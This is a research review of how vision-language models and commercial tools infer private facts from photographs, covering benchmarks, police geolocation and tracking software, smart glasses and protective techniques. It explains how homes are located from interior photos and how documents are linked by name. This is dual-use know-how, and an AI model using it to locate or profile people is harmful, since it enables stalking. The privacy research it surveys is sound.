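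| An oar in the colours of a rowing club | The person rows and lives in the club's town | They were visiting a regatta |

The clogs suggest a nurse or a chef. A restaurant chef would normally be at work by ten past five, so the cereal makes the hospital more likely, although neither picture is good evidence alone. The oven shows that the cake picture comes from the same kitchen, but not whose birthday it was, so a careful agent would leave the age open. If a careless agent adds it anyway, the merged profile describes a 34-year-old who works nights at a hospital and rows for a particular club.

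Suppose the town has 200,000 inhabitants, of whom 1,000 work nights at a hospital, 4,000 are 34 years old and 500 belong to the rowing club. Each fact alone fits at least 500 people. If the facts are independent, about 20 of the night workers are 34, and the chance that at least one of them belongs to the rowing club is about 5%. So if the profile is right, it probably fits nobody else in town.

But the profile may well be wrong. If it rests on four independent conclusions, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 41%. Each added detail makes the profile fit fewer people, but also adds another chance of error. Comparing pictures helps if it makes the individual conclusions more reliable, as the cereal does for the clogs.

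CPRT is meant for single images, but we can apply it to the whole album. Age, location, activity and lifestyle would give a raw score of 20, which is less than the 30 for a first name.

### Ten photographs from each volunteer

In May 2025, Liu and colleagues created PAPI, a dataset of photographs from 251 volunteers in 31 occupations, to test HolmesEye. Each volunteer supplied ten pictures and reported 12 facts about themselves, including their age, income, health and Myers-Briggs personality type.

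Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79.7 out of 100 when given a person's pictures and a single detailed prompt. HolmesEye scored 90.5 using the same model. Fifty people with higher education, who could search the web, scored 75.5 on a random sample of 50 profiles. They took about eleven and a half minutes per profile, while HolmesEye took less than three and a half.

These scores include partial credit, so they aren't percentages of correct answers. For attributes on a scale, such as income level, a near miss earned some credit. For age, region, occupation and personality type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how close each answer was to the truth, so the best-performing model graded some of its own answers. The scores therefore can't be compared with GPT-4V's 77.6% on single pictures from Reddit.

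Scores rose considerably with more pictures. With the single prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.2 on five pictures, 72.5 on seven and 79.7 on ten, but an eleventh picture added only 0.4 points. The model may not have combined evidence from different pictures to make these gains. For example, if only the eighth picture contains a hint about income, a model that sees ten pictures can use that picture alone, while a model that sees five will miss the hint.

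A better test of combination is to remove the step in which HolmesEye compares pictures. Doing so lowered its overall score from 90.5 to 84.9. The loss was concentrated in certain attributes: the score for occupation fell from 94.3 to 79.6, but the score for sex fell only from 91.4 to 90.4. Removing the step that examines each picture separately lowered the overall score almost as much, to 85.1, so comparing pictures was useful but not uniquely important.

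An ordinary album would probably reveal less, because the researchers asked the volunteers to choose pictures that subtly reflected the 12 facts, then checked that the pictures did so. Some volunteers substituted similar public pictures for their own. Liu and colleagues found that the models too often placed people in higher socioeconomic groups, and more pictures of nice restaurants might make this error worse.

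### Linking evidence to one person

In the PAPI tests, the model is told that all ten pictures belong to one person. *MultiPriv*, from November 2025, tests whether models can make that connection themselves. Its dataset includes ten images for each of 40 invented people, among them portraits, medical reports and vehicle documents. Another 1,119 images test whether models can recognise and read private information at all. There are nine types of task, in English and Chinese, and five require linking or inference.

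Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.87 out of 1 on the linking tasks. A version with about one-eighth as many parameters did equally well, so this kind of linking doesn't require an especially large model. GPT-5 scored only 0.46, mainly because it refused about 45% of the questions. It got 91% of the rest right, although these may have been the easier ones. GPT-5 refused more often when set to reason more, from 30% of questions at the lowest setting to 68% at the highest.

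Most of the links depend on explicit identifiers. In one example, the model is given the date of a medical examination and has to find information about the patient. To do this, it must read the patient's name on the medical report, find the same name on a vehicle licence and copy the address from it. This shows that models can connect documents once a name is available, but it is little evidence of whether they could tell that two unlabelled kitchens belong to the same person.

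The researchers conclude that reasoning matters more than perception, partly because many models scored higher on the reasoning tasks than on the perception tasks. But the two scores measure different things. The perception score includes drawing an accurate box around a detail and copying text exactly, which can be difficult even for a model that understands the picture. A fairer comparison would make the same task harder in one respect at a time.

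### What images add to text

People often post photographs with text, and the text may already reveal what the photograph would. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured what photographs add, using PRISM, a dataset of more than 500 invented social media users. The researchers drew the users' ages, sexes and locations from population statistics and based their incomes on their occupations. Language models then wrote posts for each user, and an image generator illustrated them.

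Six models tried to infer 12 attributes, first from the text alone and then from the text and images together. Two language models graded the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows the average over the six models for seven of the attributes:

| Attribute | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 18.5 | 92.9 |
| Age | 7.2 | 44.0 |
| Appearance | 4.4 | 28.5 |
| Occupation | 59.2 | 72.2 |
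| Location | 49.8 | 48.0 |
| Hobbies | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| Income | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The increase for sex is less impressive than it looks. A model that always guessed a person's sex would be right about half the time, so a score of 18.5 suggests that the models often gave no answer when they had only text. Adding images may have led them to answer more often as well as more accurately. Images made the answers about hobbies worse, perhaps because people write about their hobbies and a picture of one afternoon distracts from what they wrote.

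The income scores show how much these results depend on the dataset. No model scored above 6 for income in PRISM, but HolmesEye scored 93.6 in PAPI. PAPI's volunteers chose pictures that hinted at their income, and close guesses earned credit. PRISM's posts may contain hardly any evidence of income, since the human participants scored zero.

Those participants were 20 computer science students, who saw a random subset of the profiles and could use search engines and language models. Across the 12 attributes, the students averaged 37 and the best model, Google's Gemini, averaged 49. (The published average for Gemini is 54, but this doesn't match its scores on the individual attributes.) The students did better than Gemini on education and relationship status, but Gemini did much better on age, occupation and shopping habits.

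### Measuring exposure across posts

SopriBench, which Peng and colleagues released in June 2026, records whether a model needs several posts to infer each attribute, which PRISM cannot show. It has 50 invented users with ten posts each and 1,569 images in total. Every user has a hidden profile, and a plan specifies which facts the posts reveal and where the clues are. Of the 781 revealed facts, the researchers classify 8.0% as explicit, 28.6% as implicit in a single post and 63.4% as requiring several posts. A separate difficulty rating puts only 50.7% in the group requiring several posts, so the exact share is uncertain.

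The researchers measure success with the Privacy Exposure Score (PES), which gives more credit for precise and sensitive answers:

PES = Σ(g × s) / Σs

For each revealed fact, g is how precisely the model inferred it, from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for an exact one, and s is how sensitive the fact is, from 1 to 5. Suppose the posts reveal a home address (s = 4), a health condition (s = 4) and a hobby (s = 1). A model that names only the right city (say g = 0.5), gets the health condition wrong (g = 0) and names the exact hobby (g = 1) has a PES of (0.5 × 4 + 0 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 9 = 0.33. If the city counted as right and all three facts had equal weight, the score would be 0.67.

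CPRT scores the cues present, whereas PES scores what a model inferred from them. If four unremarkable photographs together reveal an address, PES counts the address. But it scores each fact separately, so it doesn't reflect that several mildly sensitive facts together may identify someone.

Argus had a PES of 0.55, compared with 0.44 for a single agent with the same tools. The difference was largest for facts that required several posts (0.56 against 0.39) and smallest for facts in the text of one post (0.65 against 0.60). When the researchers removed the shared record in which Argus keeps its evidence and hypotheses, its score on facts that required several posts fell from 0.56 to 0.38. These results are better evidence that cues are being combined than the PAPI results are, because the researchers know which facts no single post reveals.

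Part of the advantage may come from extra computation. Argus made about 46 model calls per user and took nine minutes, while the single agent made about eight calls and took five minutes. Argus also used several different models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the invented profiles and posts.

Checking hypotheses made Argus more selective. Without this step, it gave at least a roughly correct answer for 74% of the revealed facts instead of 71%, but its PES fell from 0.55 to 0.50. It made more broad guesses and fewer precise ones. PES probably understates the value of checking, because it ignores false claims about the 612 facts in the hidden profiles that the posts don't reveal.

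GPT-5.5 judged the answers and was also the main model in Argus, so its judgments could have favoured Argus. To check for this bias, two people reviewed the judgments on 78 of the facts. They agreed with GPT-5.5 on more than 90% of them, and the ranking of the methods was the same under the human judgments.

### What invented people cannot show

Testing on invented users exposes no real people, and Li and colleagues point out that it would be paradoxical to ask real people for informed consent to a test of how far a model can violate their privacy. But the researchers decide how much an invented account reveals. The average SopriBench user reveals 15.6 facts in ten posts by design, and Peng and colleagues state that the benchmark doesn't estimate how common such leaks are.

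Invented accounts are also tidier than real ones, because every clue was put there to fit one consistent person. A real account may include a partner's cake, a borrowed flat, a ten-year-old picture and a joke that only friends understand. These misleading details make it harder for an agent to infer a correct profile and more likely that it will produce a convincing but wrong one.

Real accounts may also reveal more than invented ones. Peng and colleagues based their patterns on 318 public accounts on Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote. Those accounts averaged 35 posts and 147 images each, while the invented users have 10 posts and about 31 images each. The researchers also removed accidental identifying details from the generated pictures, the kind a careless photographer would leave in. But the real accounts aren't typical, because the team looked for accounts with plenty of contextual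 detail.

The generated pictures look fairly realistic. In a survey, 104 people correctly judged whether a picture was real or generated 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers emphasise a lower score of 0.44, which gives only half credit for correct answers marked "probably". Picking one of the four possible answers at random would score about 0.38 on average.

To find out what real accounts reveal, researchers would need account holders to confirm or correct the inferred profiles. PAPI's volunteers supplied the true answers, but they chose the pictures with those answers in mind.

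## Who uses these inferences, and what harm has followed?

Some police forces, photo services and makers of camera glasses already use software that draws conclusions about people from pictures of them or their surroundings. The companies' statements confirm much of this. There is also good evidence that covert filming and strangers viewing intimate footage have harmed people. Confirmed cases of harm caused by a model working out a private fact from a photograph are much harder to find.

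### Raven and GeoSpy

In October 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that the Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida use Raven, a program that can locate some homes from a picture of the interior. TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) summarises the report. Raven's maker, Graylark Technologies, originally called the program GeoSpy and trained it on millions of images to recognise geographical clues such as architecture and soil. The company renamed it when it added the ability to identify individual homes.

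Raven picks out distinctive details in a photograph and looks for online pictures of the same property. It can match two different photographs of one home, whereas an ordinary reverse image search mostly finds copies of the same picture. In a demonstration, Graylark's chief executive, Daniel Heinen, searched a region using a photograph of a washing machine and dryer. 404 Media found that the results quoted listings on the holiday rental sites Airbnb and Vrbo. Another demonstration suggested that Raven also used pictures from Zillow, an American property site.

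Raven therefore seems able to find a home only if someone has advertised it with pictures. That person is often a landlord or a previous owner, so a tenant who has never posted a photograph may be easier to find than a neighbour who posts often but whose flat has never been advertised. Raven could also match the wrong flat, since a developer may put the same appliances and tiles in every flat in a building. Graylark chose what to demonstrate, and TechSpot reports no error rate and no investigation in which Raven led police to the right address.

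Heinen presents the program as a tool for trafficking cases. Traffickers sometimes exploit people in short-term rentals, and a match can turn an unidentified room into what he calls "a location lead they can verify and pursue". The data suits this purpose fairly well, because short-term rentals are the homes most likely to have detailed pictures online, but less well if Raven also searches Zillow, which would add ordinary family homes. Airbnb said it tries to limit automated collection of its data and was reviewing the matter. Zillow said its terms forbid such collection, and Vrbo didn't respond.

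Anyone could use GeoSpy, Graylark's geolocation tool, when it first launched. Some people in the company's Discord chat server then asked for help stalking women, and Graylark restricted the tool to businesses and government agencies. TechSpot doesn't report that any of the people who asked found the woman they were looking for.

Restricting access keeps out strangers but not people who misuse a tool they have at work. Dozens of American police officers have been accused of using licence plate readers, including Flock's, to stalk women. Those systems read plates and don't interpret rooms, so the accusations aren't evidence about Raven's accuracy or its users. But they are a reason to doubt that limiting a tool to police will stop anyone from using it to look up an ex-partner.

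### Veritone Track

While Raven looks for places, Track, a program from the American company Veritone, follows people through video without using their faces. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities. Federal prosecutors began using it in criminal investigations in August 2024.

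Track lets an operator search for people by body size, gender, hair, shoes, clothing and accessories, and can arrange their appearances across several cameras into a timeline. The footage may come from police body cameras, drones, YouTube, or residents who send in recordings from their phones and doorbells. Operators can't search by skin colour, but a Veritone spokesperson said the algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart. In 2025, Track worked only on recorded video, and Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, expected a version for live video within a year.

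Steelberg said the product came from Veritone asking itself how to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". In StateScoop's *New vehicle and people tracking software doesn't need biometrics or license plates*, Jon Gacek, who runs the company's public-sector business, said that police wanted to follow suspects in riots and organised shop thefts, and generally knew who they were looking for. He also mentioned a university police chief who had access to 3,000 cameras and no practical way to watch them all.

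If police already know a suspect's name, Track only has to find that person in many hours of video. Gacek calls it a "culling tool" that speeds up the search for important footage, and denies that it is a general surveillance tool. Steelberg hopes it will clear innocent people as well as catch guilty ones.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which learned of Track from MIT Technology Review, said it was the first such system it had seen in large-scale use in the United States. Jay Stanley, an ACLU analyst, accepts that Track will help solve some crimes but expects it to make overuse and abuse easier too. His colleague Nathan Wessler points out that police can now search footage they would once have ignored because it shows no clear faces. If someone wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter, he argues, following them across many days of footage would be much like using face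 recognition.

The research on clothing supports Wessler's example. Changing clothes makes people harder to match from one day to the next, and someone who wears the same coat every day loses much of that protection. Gacek's description can still be accurate when an agency searches one evening's footage for one suspect. But the agency can also choose to load a month of footage into the same software and search for everyone with a certain backpack.

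Nobody quoted by MIT Technology Review described a wrongful arrest or other confirmed harm from Track. Steelberg said that several ongoing court cases included evidence from it, but he couldn't name them. It was unclear whether agencies were using it in places that ban face recognition. Such bans spread partly because officers trusted face recognition too much and arrested the wrong people. A match based on a common jacket could lead to the same mistake.

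Veritone's more recent customer totals don't show how many agencies use Track, because they also cover the company's other products. In June 2026, Veritone announced that it had signed 21 new customers in the first quarter and had "hundreds" in state and local government and education.

### Photo libraries and assistants

Far more people encounter these inferences on their own phones. Google Photos sorts pictures into face groups, each meant to contain one person. Google says in its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* that its inferences include "guessing the age and locations of your top face groups" and "insights related to your life". The app uses these inferences to answer questions about the user's pictures and to create personalised albums and edits. Users can also name the people in the groups, record how they are related and give the app facts to remember.

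The most common face groups in a person's Google Photos library probably include relatives and close friends. The library may therefore contain an estimated age and location for a friend who appears in 200 pictures, even if that friend has never used Google Photos. The library's owner can correct or delete these labels, but the friend may not know they exist.

Google says that it doesn't use personal data in Photos for advertising or to train generative models outside Photos, but both promises have exceptions for people who connect Photos to another Google service. That service may use some of the data to personalise content, including advertisements. Google may also train models on summaries of the pictures and inferences from them, though not directly on the pictures.

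One such connection is Personal Intelligence, a feature that Google released to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it lets the Gemini assistant find licence plate numbers in photographs and plan holidays based on past trips. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes how its writer asked for the tyre size of the family minivan. Gemini suggested tyres for daily driving and others for all-weather use, and mentioned the family's road trips to Oklahoma, which it had found in Google Photos. It had used holiday pictures to infer how the family drives, although the question was only about tyre size.

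If users allow it, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, analyses pictures they haven't posted. In a Facebook pop-up quoted by Hyperallergic (2025), Meta said that Meta AI could analyse "media and facial features" and use details such as the date and "presence of people or objects". In April 2026, Meta announced a version of this feature for the European Union and the United Kingdom (*Now Rolling Out*, 2026). It searches the phone's camera roll for pictures worth sharing and suggests collages and edits, which only the user can see.

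Meta says it doesn't use these pictures to target advertisements. It also says it doesn't use them to improve its AI unless the user publishes or shares them while using one of its AI features. The camera roll analysis stays off until the user turns it on. But the user's consent covers everyone in the camera roll, including a colleague who agreed to one picture at an office party and never heard about the analysis.

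Apple's Photos app has used clothing to recognise people since 2021. Apple explained that the app compares upper bodies only within a "moment", a set of pictures taken at about the same time and place, because people are then probably wearing the same clothes. The method is similar in principle to what Veritone sells to police, but it searches only one user's pictures, and AppleInsider reported that the matching runs on the device.

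The companies describe these features but do not publish how often the guesses are right. Google warns that its Gemini features in Photos may give inaccurate or inappropriate information. A wrong guess about a cousin's age may only produce a silly caption, but the same mistake could matter more once other services use the inference.

### Camera glasses

Meta sold more than seven million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, up from two million in the previous two years combined, according to Tangermann's *Meta Workers Say They're Seeing Disturbing Things Through Users' Smart Glasses*. The wearer can take photographs, record video and ask an assistant about whatever is in view. *Smart glasses* (2026), a warning from the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that if the wearer says "describe what I see", the AI system takes a picture and interprets it. The picture includes anyone standing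 in front of the wearer, even if the question was about a menu.

The wearer's questions mostly determine what the assistant infers about a bystander, but not what happens to the picture afterwards. In a letter to Meta in October 2026, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey cited the company's disclosures that it may keep images processed by the glasses' AI features and use them for training, with the help of human reviewers. Yildirim (2026) covers the letter in *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* and also notes that US immigration agents have worn the glasses on raids, but doesn't report whether they used the AI features.

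Human review of footage from Meta's smart glasses has already exposed people's private moments. Meta advertised the glasses as "built with privacy at their core" when they went on pre-order in 2023, according to Gioino (2026) in *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses*. In February 2026, workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told two Swedish newspapers what they had seen while labelling the footage. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports that they saw people having sex, using the toilet, undressing and handling bank details.

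According to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*, Meta replied that contractors sometimes examine what people share with Meta AI, after filtering that includes blurring. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the newspapers' investigation, saying Sama did not meet its standards. On 16 April, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. More than 70 people have since sued Meta over the exposure of their intimate images. According to Yildirim, the plaintiffs say they often didn't know their own glasses had captured those moments, so wearers as well as bystanders may have been affected.

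These people complain that strangers watched them, not that a model inferred something about them. But the strangers were workers labelling the footage to teach Meta's AI to interpret what the glasses record, so these people lost their privacy while the company was improving that ability.

#### Whether bystanders know

Meta's glasses have a small white light that blinks when they take a picture or video. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a survey by HateAid, a German organisation that campaigns against digital violence, in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal and 65% couldn't confidently tell the glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid has an interest in the result because it wants Germany to ban sales of one model, but wearers share some of its doubts.

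In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers and 293 other people in China. Even after learning how the light works, only 35% of the wearers and 41% of the others thought the light was sufficient. Participants also imagined being in six situations and rated their privacy concerns from 1 to 7. Those in the role of bystander averaged 5.07 and wearers 4.59. Bystanders worried most about a stranger recording them in a gym (5.46) or a hospital (5.26), yet wearers on average considered recording at least slightly reasonable even in the gym.

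Between 65% and 90% of the bystanders, depending on the situation, said they would do something about it, most often by avoiding the camera. Real behaviour may differ, partly because people can't avoid glasses they don't notice. More than 80% of the participants had a degree, so the exact percentages may not apply to the general population. But similar worries were also common in a CNIL survey of 2,128 adults in France, where 67% saw smart glasses as a risk to privacy.

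Some newer devices record automatically. The Looki L1, a wearable camera that went on sale in August 2025, captures short clips when it detects a change in the surroundings or in what the wearer is doing. AI then turns the clips into daily summaries and an archive that the wearer can search by asking questions in ordinary language. Someone could use the archive to find out about a passerby weeks after the camera recorded them.

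### Stalking, burglary and fraud

Covert filming with camera glasses has clearly harmed people. *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026) describes men who wore Meta's glasses into massage parlours across the United States, asked the workers for sex and posted the videos on Instagram, some to accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. Cole also cites a January 2026 BBC report about a woman who was "bombarded" with calls after her phone number appeared online with a video of her, and whom men who had seen the video stalked at work. *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* (CBS News, 2026) reports on another woman who spoke out after someone secretly filmed her.

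None of these accounts describes a model inferring anything. In the BBC case, the callers used a phone number posted with the video. Cole doesn't explain how the men found the woman's workplace. They may have recognised it in the video, found it through her number or known it already.

The closest evidence that inference itself has been misused remains the requests in GeoSpy's chat group, which show intent but no victim. TechSpot, Cole and CBS News report no burglary or fraud that relied on a model's inferences from a photograph. There is too little public evidence to estimate how common such crimes are.

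Harm from these inferences may be rare, because someone who wants to find a person often has easier methods, such as searching for a name, asking a mutual friend or following the person home. It may also happen without anyone noticing. A query to a model leaves no trace on the photograph, so a woman who finds a stranger outside her door has no way of knowing that he located her through a picture of her kitchen.

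To confirm a case, investigators would need a record of the query, perhaps from the offender's phone or the AI company, and some sign that the offender acted on the answer. They have little reason to look for that record if they can prove the stalking without it. Bystanders first have to know that someone filmed them, as HateAid's managing director, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, told Soares.

### Benefits, and what they have in common with the harms

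Describing scenes for blind people is the benefit that depends least on private inferences. The French authority notes that promoters of camera glasses emphasise their value to people with visual or hearing impairments. *Smart glasses*, from Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, also lists greater independence for them among the benefits. An owner writing for Carleton University confirms that Meta's glasses will comment on the view when asked. None of these sources measures how much the descriptions help. But a description can be useful without guessing at private attributes, so a developer could refuse many questions about those attributes and keep most of the benefit.

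The separation isn't complete, because a model that can read its user's prescription aloud can also read a stranger's, and the camera captures bystanders either way.

Searches for missing people rely on the same capability that enables these harms. StateScoop reports that Veritone advertises Track for finding missing people, such as victims of trafficking, and Heinen makes a similar case for Raven. Both uses are plausible, although neither TechSpot nor StateScoop describes a rescue. A program that can find the hotel room where a trafficker took a picture can also find the rented flat where someone is hiding from a violent partner. The picture doesn't show why someone is searching, so the developer can't build the program to allow one use and prevent the other. It can only decide who gets access and check what they do with it.

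Investigative journalists use geolocation to check claims about where a picture was taken, for example whether a video of an explosion comes from the city named in its caption. Bellingcat has tested chatbots for this. Stalkers use the same skill, but journalists' use is usually safer because they are often locating a public event rather than someone's home, and they can check the chatbot's answer against maps and satellite images before publishing. Their work can still expose people, such as a witness whose balcony appears in the video.

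People also hope that wearable cameras will help those with failing memories. *Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,053 comments in English and Chinese about one such camera, the Looki L1. Some commenters thought it would be useful for people with dementia, while others worried about recording bystanders without their consent. English speakers more often imagined using the recordings to win arguments with partners or friends, while Chinese speakers more often feared that employers would use such devices to control workers. These are hopes and fears about one product, many probably from people who had never used it, so they are not evidence of benefit or harm. But the concern about bystanders does reflect a real difficulty with the design, because a camera that helps someone remember who visited yesterday has to record the visitor.

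## What protects people, and how well does it work?

The people a photograph could expose can be protected when someone takes it, edits it or decides whether to post it, and again if a stranger later runs it through a model. Until the picture is online, though, protection usually depends on somebody noticing what it reveals.

### How well people judge their own pictures

Orekondy and colleagues, who created VISPR, ran two studies of people's judgment. In the first, 305 participants, nearly all from the United States and India, rated how violated they would feel if they had posted each kind of information from an anonymous account and could not delete it. A rating of 5 meant that they would not give up until the moderators removed the post. The researchers used these ratings in their risk score and grouped the answers into 30 profiles. Most people ranked the kinds of information in a similar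 order, but some were about equally sensitive to everything, so a single list of what counts as private would suit some users badly.

In the second study, 50 people rated how comfortable they would be sharing photographs from the dataset if they were the people shown. They then rated the same kinds of information described in words. People underrated the risk of family photographs and cars with legible licence plates, perhaps because such pictures are common online. The two ratings agreed well for credit cards and passports. People were more cautious about pictures showing a name or birthplace than about the information itself, probably because many of these pictures showed official documents.

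On average, people's ratings of the pictures were 1.10 points away from their own stated preferences. A neural network that predicted the risk directly from the picture was 1.03 points away. A second model, which first predicted the attributes in the picture and then looked up the person's ratings for them, was 1.27 points away. But it was better than both at identifying the pictures that were risky according to people's stated preferences. The models' advantage is small and depends on the measure. Some of the people's apparent error may come from the wording, since a parent can be comfortable sharing a family photograph and still feel violated if the same facts get out by accident.

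Other objects in a picture also affect how private it seems. *More than Meets the Eye* (Akcay, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used generated pictures of a face, a paper document or a screen, with one or two objects added to the background. In the study, 92 people rated how comfortable they would be sharing the main object, from 1 to 5. A face alone averaged 3.13. Adding medicine lowered this to 1.65 and a second face lowered it to 2.61, but a landmark (2.96) or a tattoo (2.99) made no statistically significant difference. Yet a landmark can show where someone was, and a tattoo can link two pictures of the same person.

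When medicine appeared with another object, people's ratings depended only on the medicine in 65% of cases. Someone who spots a pill bottle and removes it may therefore overlook the street sign behind it. A few combinations worried people more than the individual objects did. Of the 40 participants who rated a face with both a poster and a tattoo, 37.5% were less comfortable than with either one alone. The researchers did not test these combinations for statistical significance because participants saw different ones.

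Participants were also less comfortable with the office pictures than with the café pictures. The setting may not be the reason, because the office pictures showed a man, the café pictures showed a woman, and different participants rated each set. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and 93% of them had a degree. Even in this group, only 74% said they checked photographs for personal information before sharing them, although 90% said they were concerned about their privacy online.

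### What people do once they know

In *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what VLMs can infer from social media videos. Fourteen said models could work out places or activities, and one was shocked when a model named the right street from a picture of a pigeon. Eight feared that strangers could identify or locate them. Another worry was that models could make mistakes. One participant thought a video filmed near the Batu Caves, a temple site in Malaysia, might lead a model to label its poster as a local Buddhist.

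Ten of the 17 avoided filming or posting certain things, and seven altered what they posted, usually by blurring or pixelating parts of it. They disagreed about whether altering posts helps. One estimated that pixelation works about 80% of the time but does little to hide a famous landmark, while another thought any measure short of not posting was useless. Two said their precautions at least comforted them. Effort was also an obstacle, because hiding every revealing detail takes far longer in a video of several minutes than in a single picture.

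Most of the participants were students, and 17 people are too few to show how common any of these views is. But ten wanted platforms and editing software to find the risky details for them.

### Cameras that avoid rooms and screens

A wearable camera that takes a picture every few seconds gives its owner no chance to consider each one. *PlaceAvoider* (Templeman, Korayem and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that withholds pictures of rooms the owner has declared off limits, such as a bathroom, until the owner has reviewed them. The owner first photographs each room. The program then compares every new picture with these photographs, looking at small, distinctive details and at overall colours and textures. The comparison of colours and textures still works when a picture is blurred. The program also uses the order of the pictures, because someone who was in the kitchen three seconds ago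 is probably still there.

The researchers tested the system by wearing smartphones around their necks in three homes and two workplaces, with five rooms in each. From single pictures, each method identified the right room about 64% of the time. Using both methods and the order of the pictures raised accuracy to 89.8%, ranging from 74.6% in a sparsely furnished house to 98.7% in two other places. The higher accuracy requires later pictures as well as earlier ones, which works for sorting the day's pictures in the evening. When each picture had to be classified immediately, accuracy fell to 82.6%.

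Owners can also make the filter stricter. In three of the five places, it could then catch every picture of a private room, but nearly three in ten of the pictures it withheld would be harmless. The filter works only in rooms that the owner has photographed in advance, and only on the owner's own camera, so a host who registers the bathroom gets no protection from a guest's camera glasses.

*ScreenAvoider* (Korayem, Templeman and colleagues, 2014) applied the idea to computer screens, which were the most common reason for not sharing a picture in an earlier study of people wearing cameras. Its neural network detected screens with 99.8% accuracy in the researchers' own pictures, but many of the test pictures were probably very similar to the training pictures. On pictures from 36 other people, its accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 71.4% for always answering "no screen". It missed about 15%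 of the screens, although only eight of the missed pictures showed anything sensitive.

The network was much worse at recognising what was on a screen. When it had to choose between Facebook, Gmail, Apple's messaging program and anything else, it was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Current VLMs would almost certainly do better because they can read text. Korayem and colleagues also wrote a program that displays a small machine-readable code in a corner of the screen to show which sensitive applications are open. This could protect a screen from other people's cameras too, but only if the manufacturers program the cameras to look for the code.

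*PrivacEye*, by Steil, Koelle and colleagues, describes a prototype that automatically turns a head-mounted camera off and on, using the camera's images and the wearer's eye movements. The eye movements are useful because a camera that is off can't detect when a sensitive situation has ended. None of these systems would help the student in the dormitory, who took the picture to show the room.

### Blurring, covering and replacing

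Blurring or covering part of a picture works well for hiding a fact that appears in one place, such as a card number. It works less well against inference, which can draw on the rest of the picture. For example, blurring faces does little to stop programs from matching people by their clothes and build.

*Who Can See Through You?* tested the effect of masking or replacing sensitive regions in 522 everyday photographs, using questions about eight private attributes. Three older open models answered 77% to 94% of the questions about the original pictures and 61% to 70% after a program had edited them. The edits also made the pictures less useful, as the models answered only 78% to 85% of harmless questions, down from at least 93%. These figures include both correct and incorrect answers because the dataset does not record the true facts about the people, so even a wild guess about a private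 attribute counts as a leak.

Shi and colleagues directly measured how accurately a model could locate pictures after a program had found and removed details that revealed the location. GPT-5 mini placed 10.9% of the edited pictures within 1 km of their true location, down from 17.0% before editing, and 44.0% within 25 km, down from 48.4%. Roofs, roads and trees can still provide clues to the location after a street sign is removed.

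Covering more of a picture protects the people in it better but soon leaves little to describe. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to stop models from mentioning people's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight when describing a picture. Blurring reduced such mentions by 55% for one open model, 35% for another and only 1.5% for a third. Hiding rectangular regions around the people reduced them by at least 98% for all three. But the new descriptions then had little in common with the originals, even without counting the words for these traits, because the people had been most of what there was to describe.

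Some programs replace a face with an artificial one. This looks more natural than a blur but doesn't change the person's body shape or skin tone.

### Small changes to the pixels

A VLM calculates its answer from pixel values, so a program can compute small changes to those values that alter the answer while the picture looks almost the same to people. The method in *Who Can See Through You?* adjusts a picture repeatedly until a model tends to reply "unknown" to private questions but still answers harmless ones. It limits how much each pixel can change so that the picture still looks normal. On pictures altered this way, the three models answered 14% to 25% of the private questions and 89% to 95% of the harmless ones.

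This works much better than masking, but the program needs access to a model's internals to compute the changes. Someone who posts a photograph doesn't know which model a stranger will use, and users don't have that access to the leading commercial models.

Xing and colleagues tested whether such changes also work on other models. Their program, PrivMark, starts with pairs of descriptions. For example, one might mention a young Asian woman with brown eyes, and the other only a person. PrivMark records a model's internal values for both and averages the differences over many pairs to find the direction in which the values move when the model leaves out personal details. A second set of pairs gives the direction for refusing a direct question. PrivMark then changes a picture's pixels so that the picture pushes the model's values in these directions.

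When PrivMark altered pictures only to reduce mentions of personal details, those mentions fell by 60% to 86% on the three open models for which it computed the changes. When the same picture also had to make the model refuse direct questions, mentions fell by 48% and 59% on the two models tested. The changes that reduced mentions also lowered the models' accuracy on unrelated questions by a fifth to a quarter.

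The protection was much weaker on commercial models. The table compares how much the protection and random noise of the same strength reduced mentions of personal details.

| Model describing the picture | Random noise | Changes computed on LLaVA-1.5 | Changes computed on Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.4% | 24.0% | 35.0% |

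All three commercial models are now more than a year old, so the table doesn't show whether the changes would affect current ones. The five attributes are also mostly visible on the person, so the test is a poor guide to inferences from rooms and belongings. Xing and colleagues say that presenting PrivMark to users as a guarantee of privacy would claim more than they measured. They also leave open whether someone who knows the method could defeat it.

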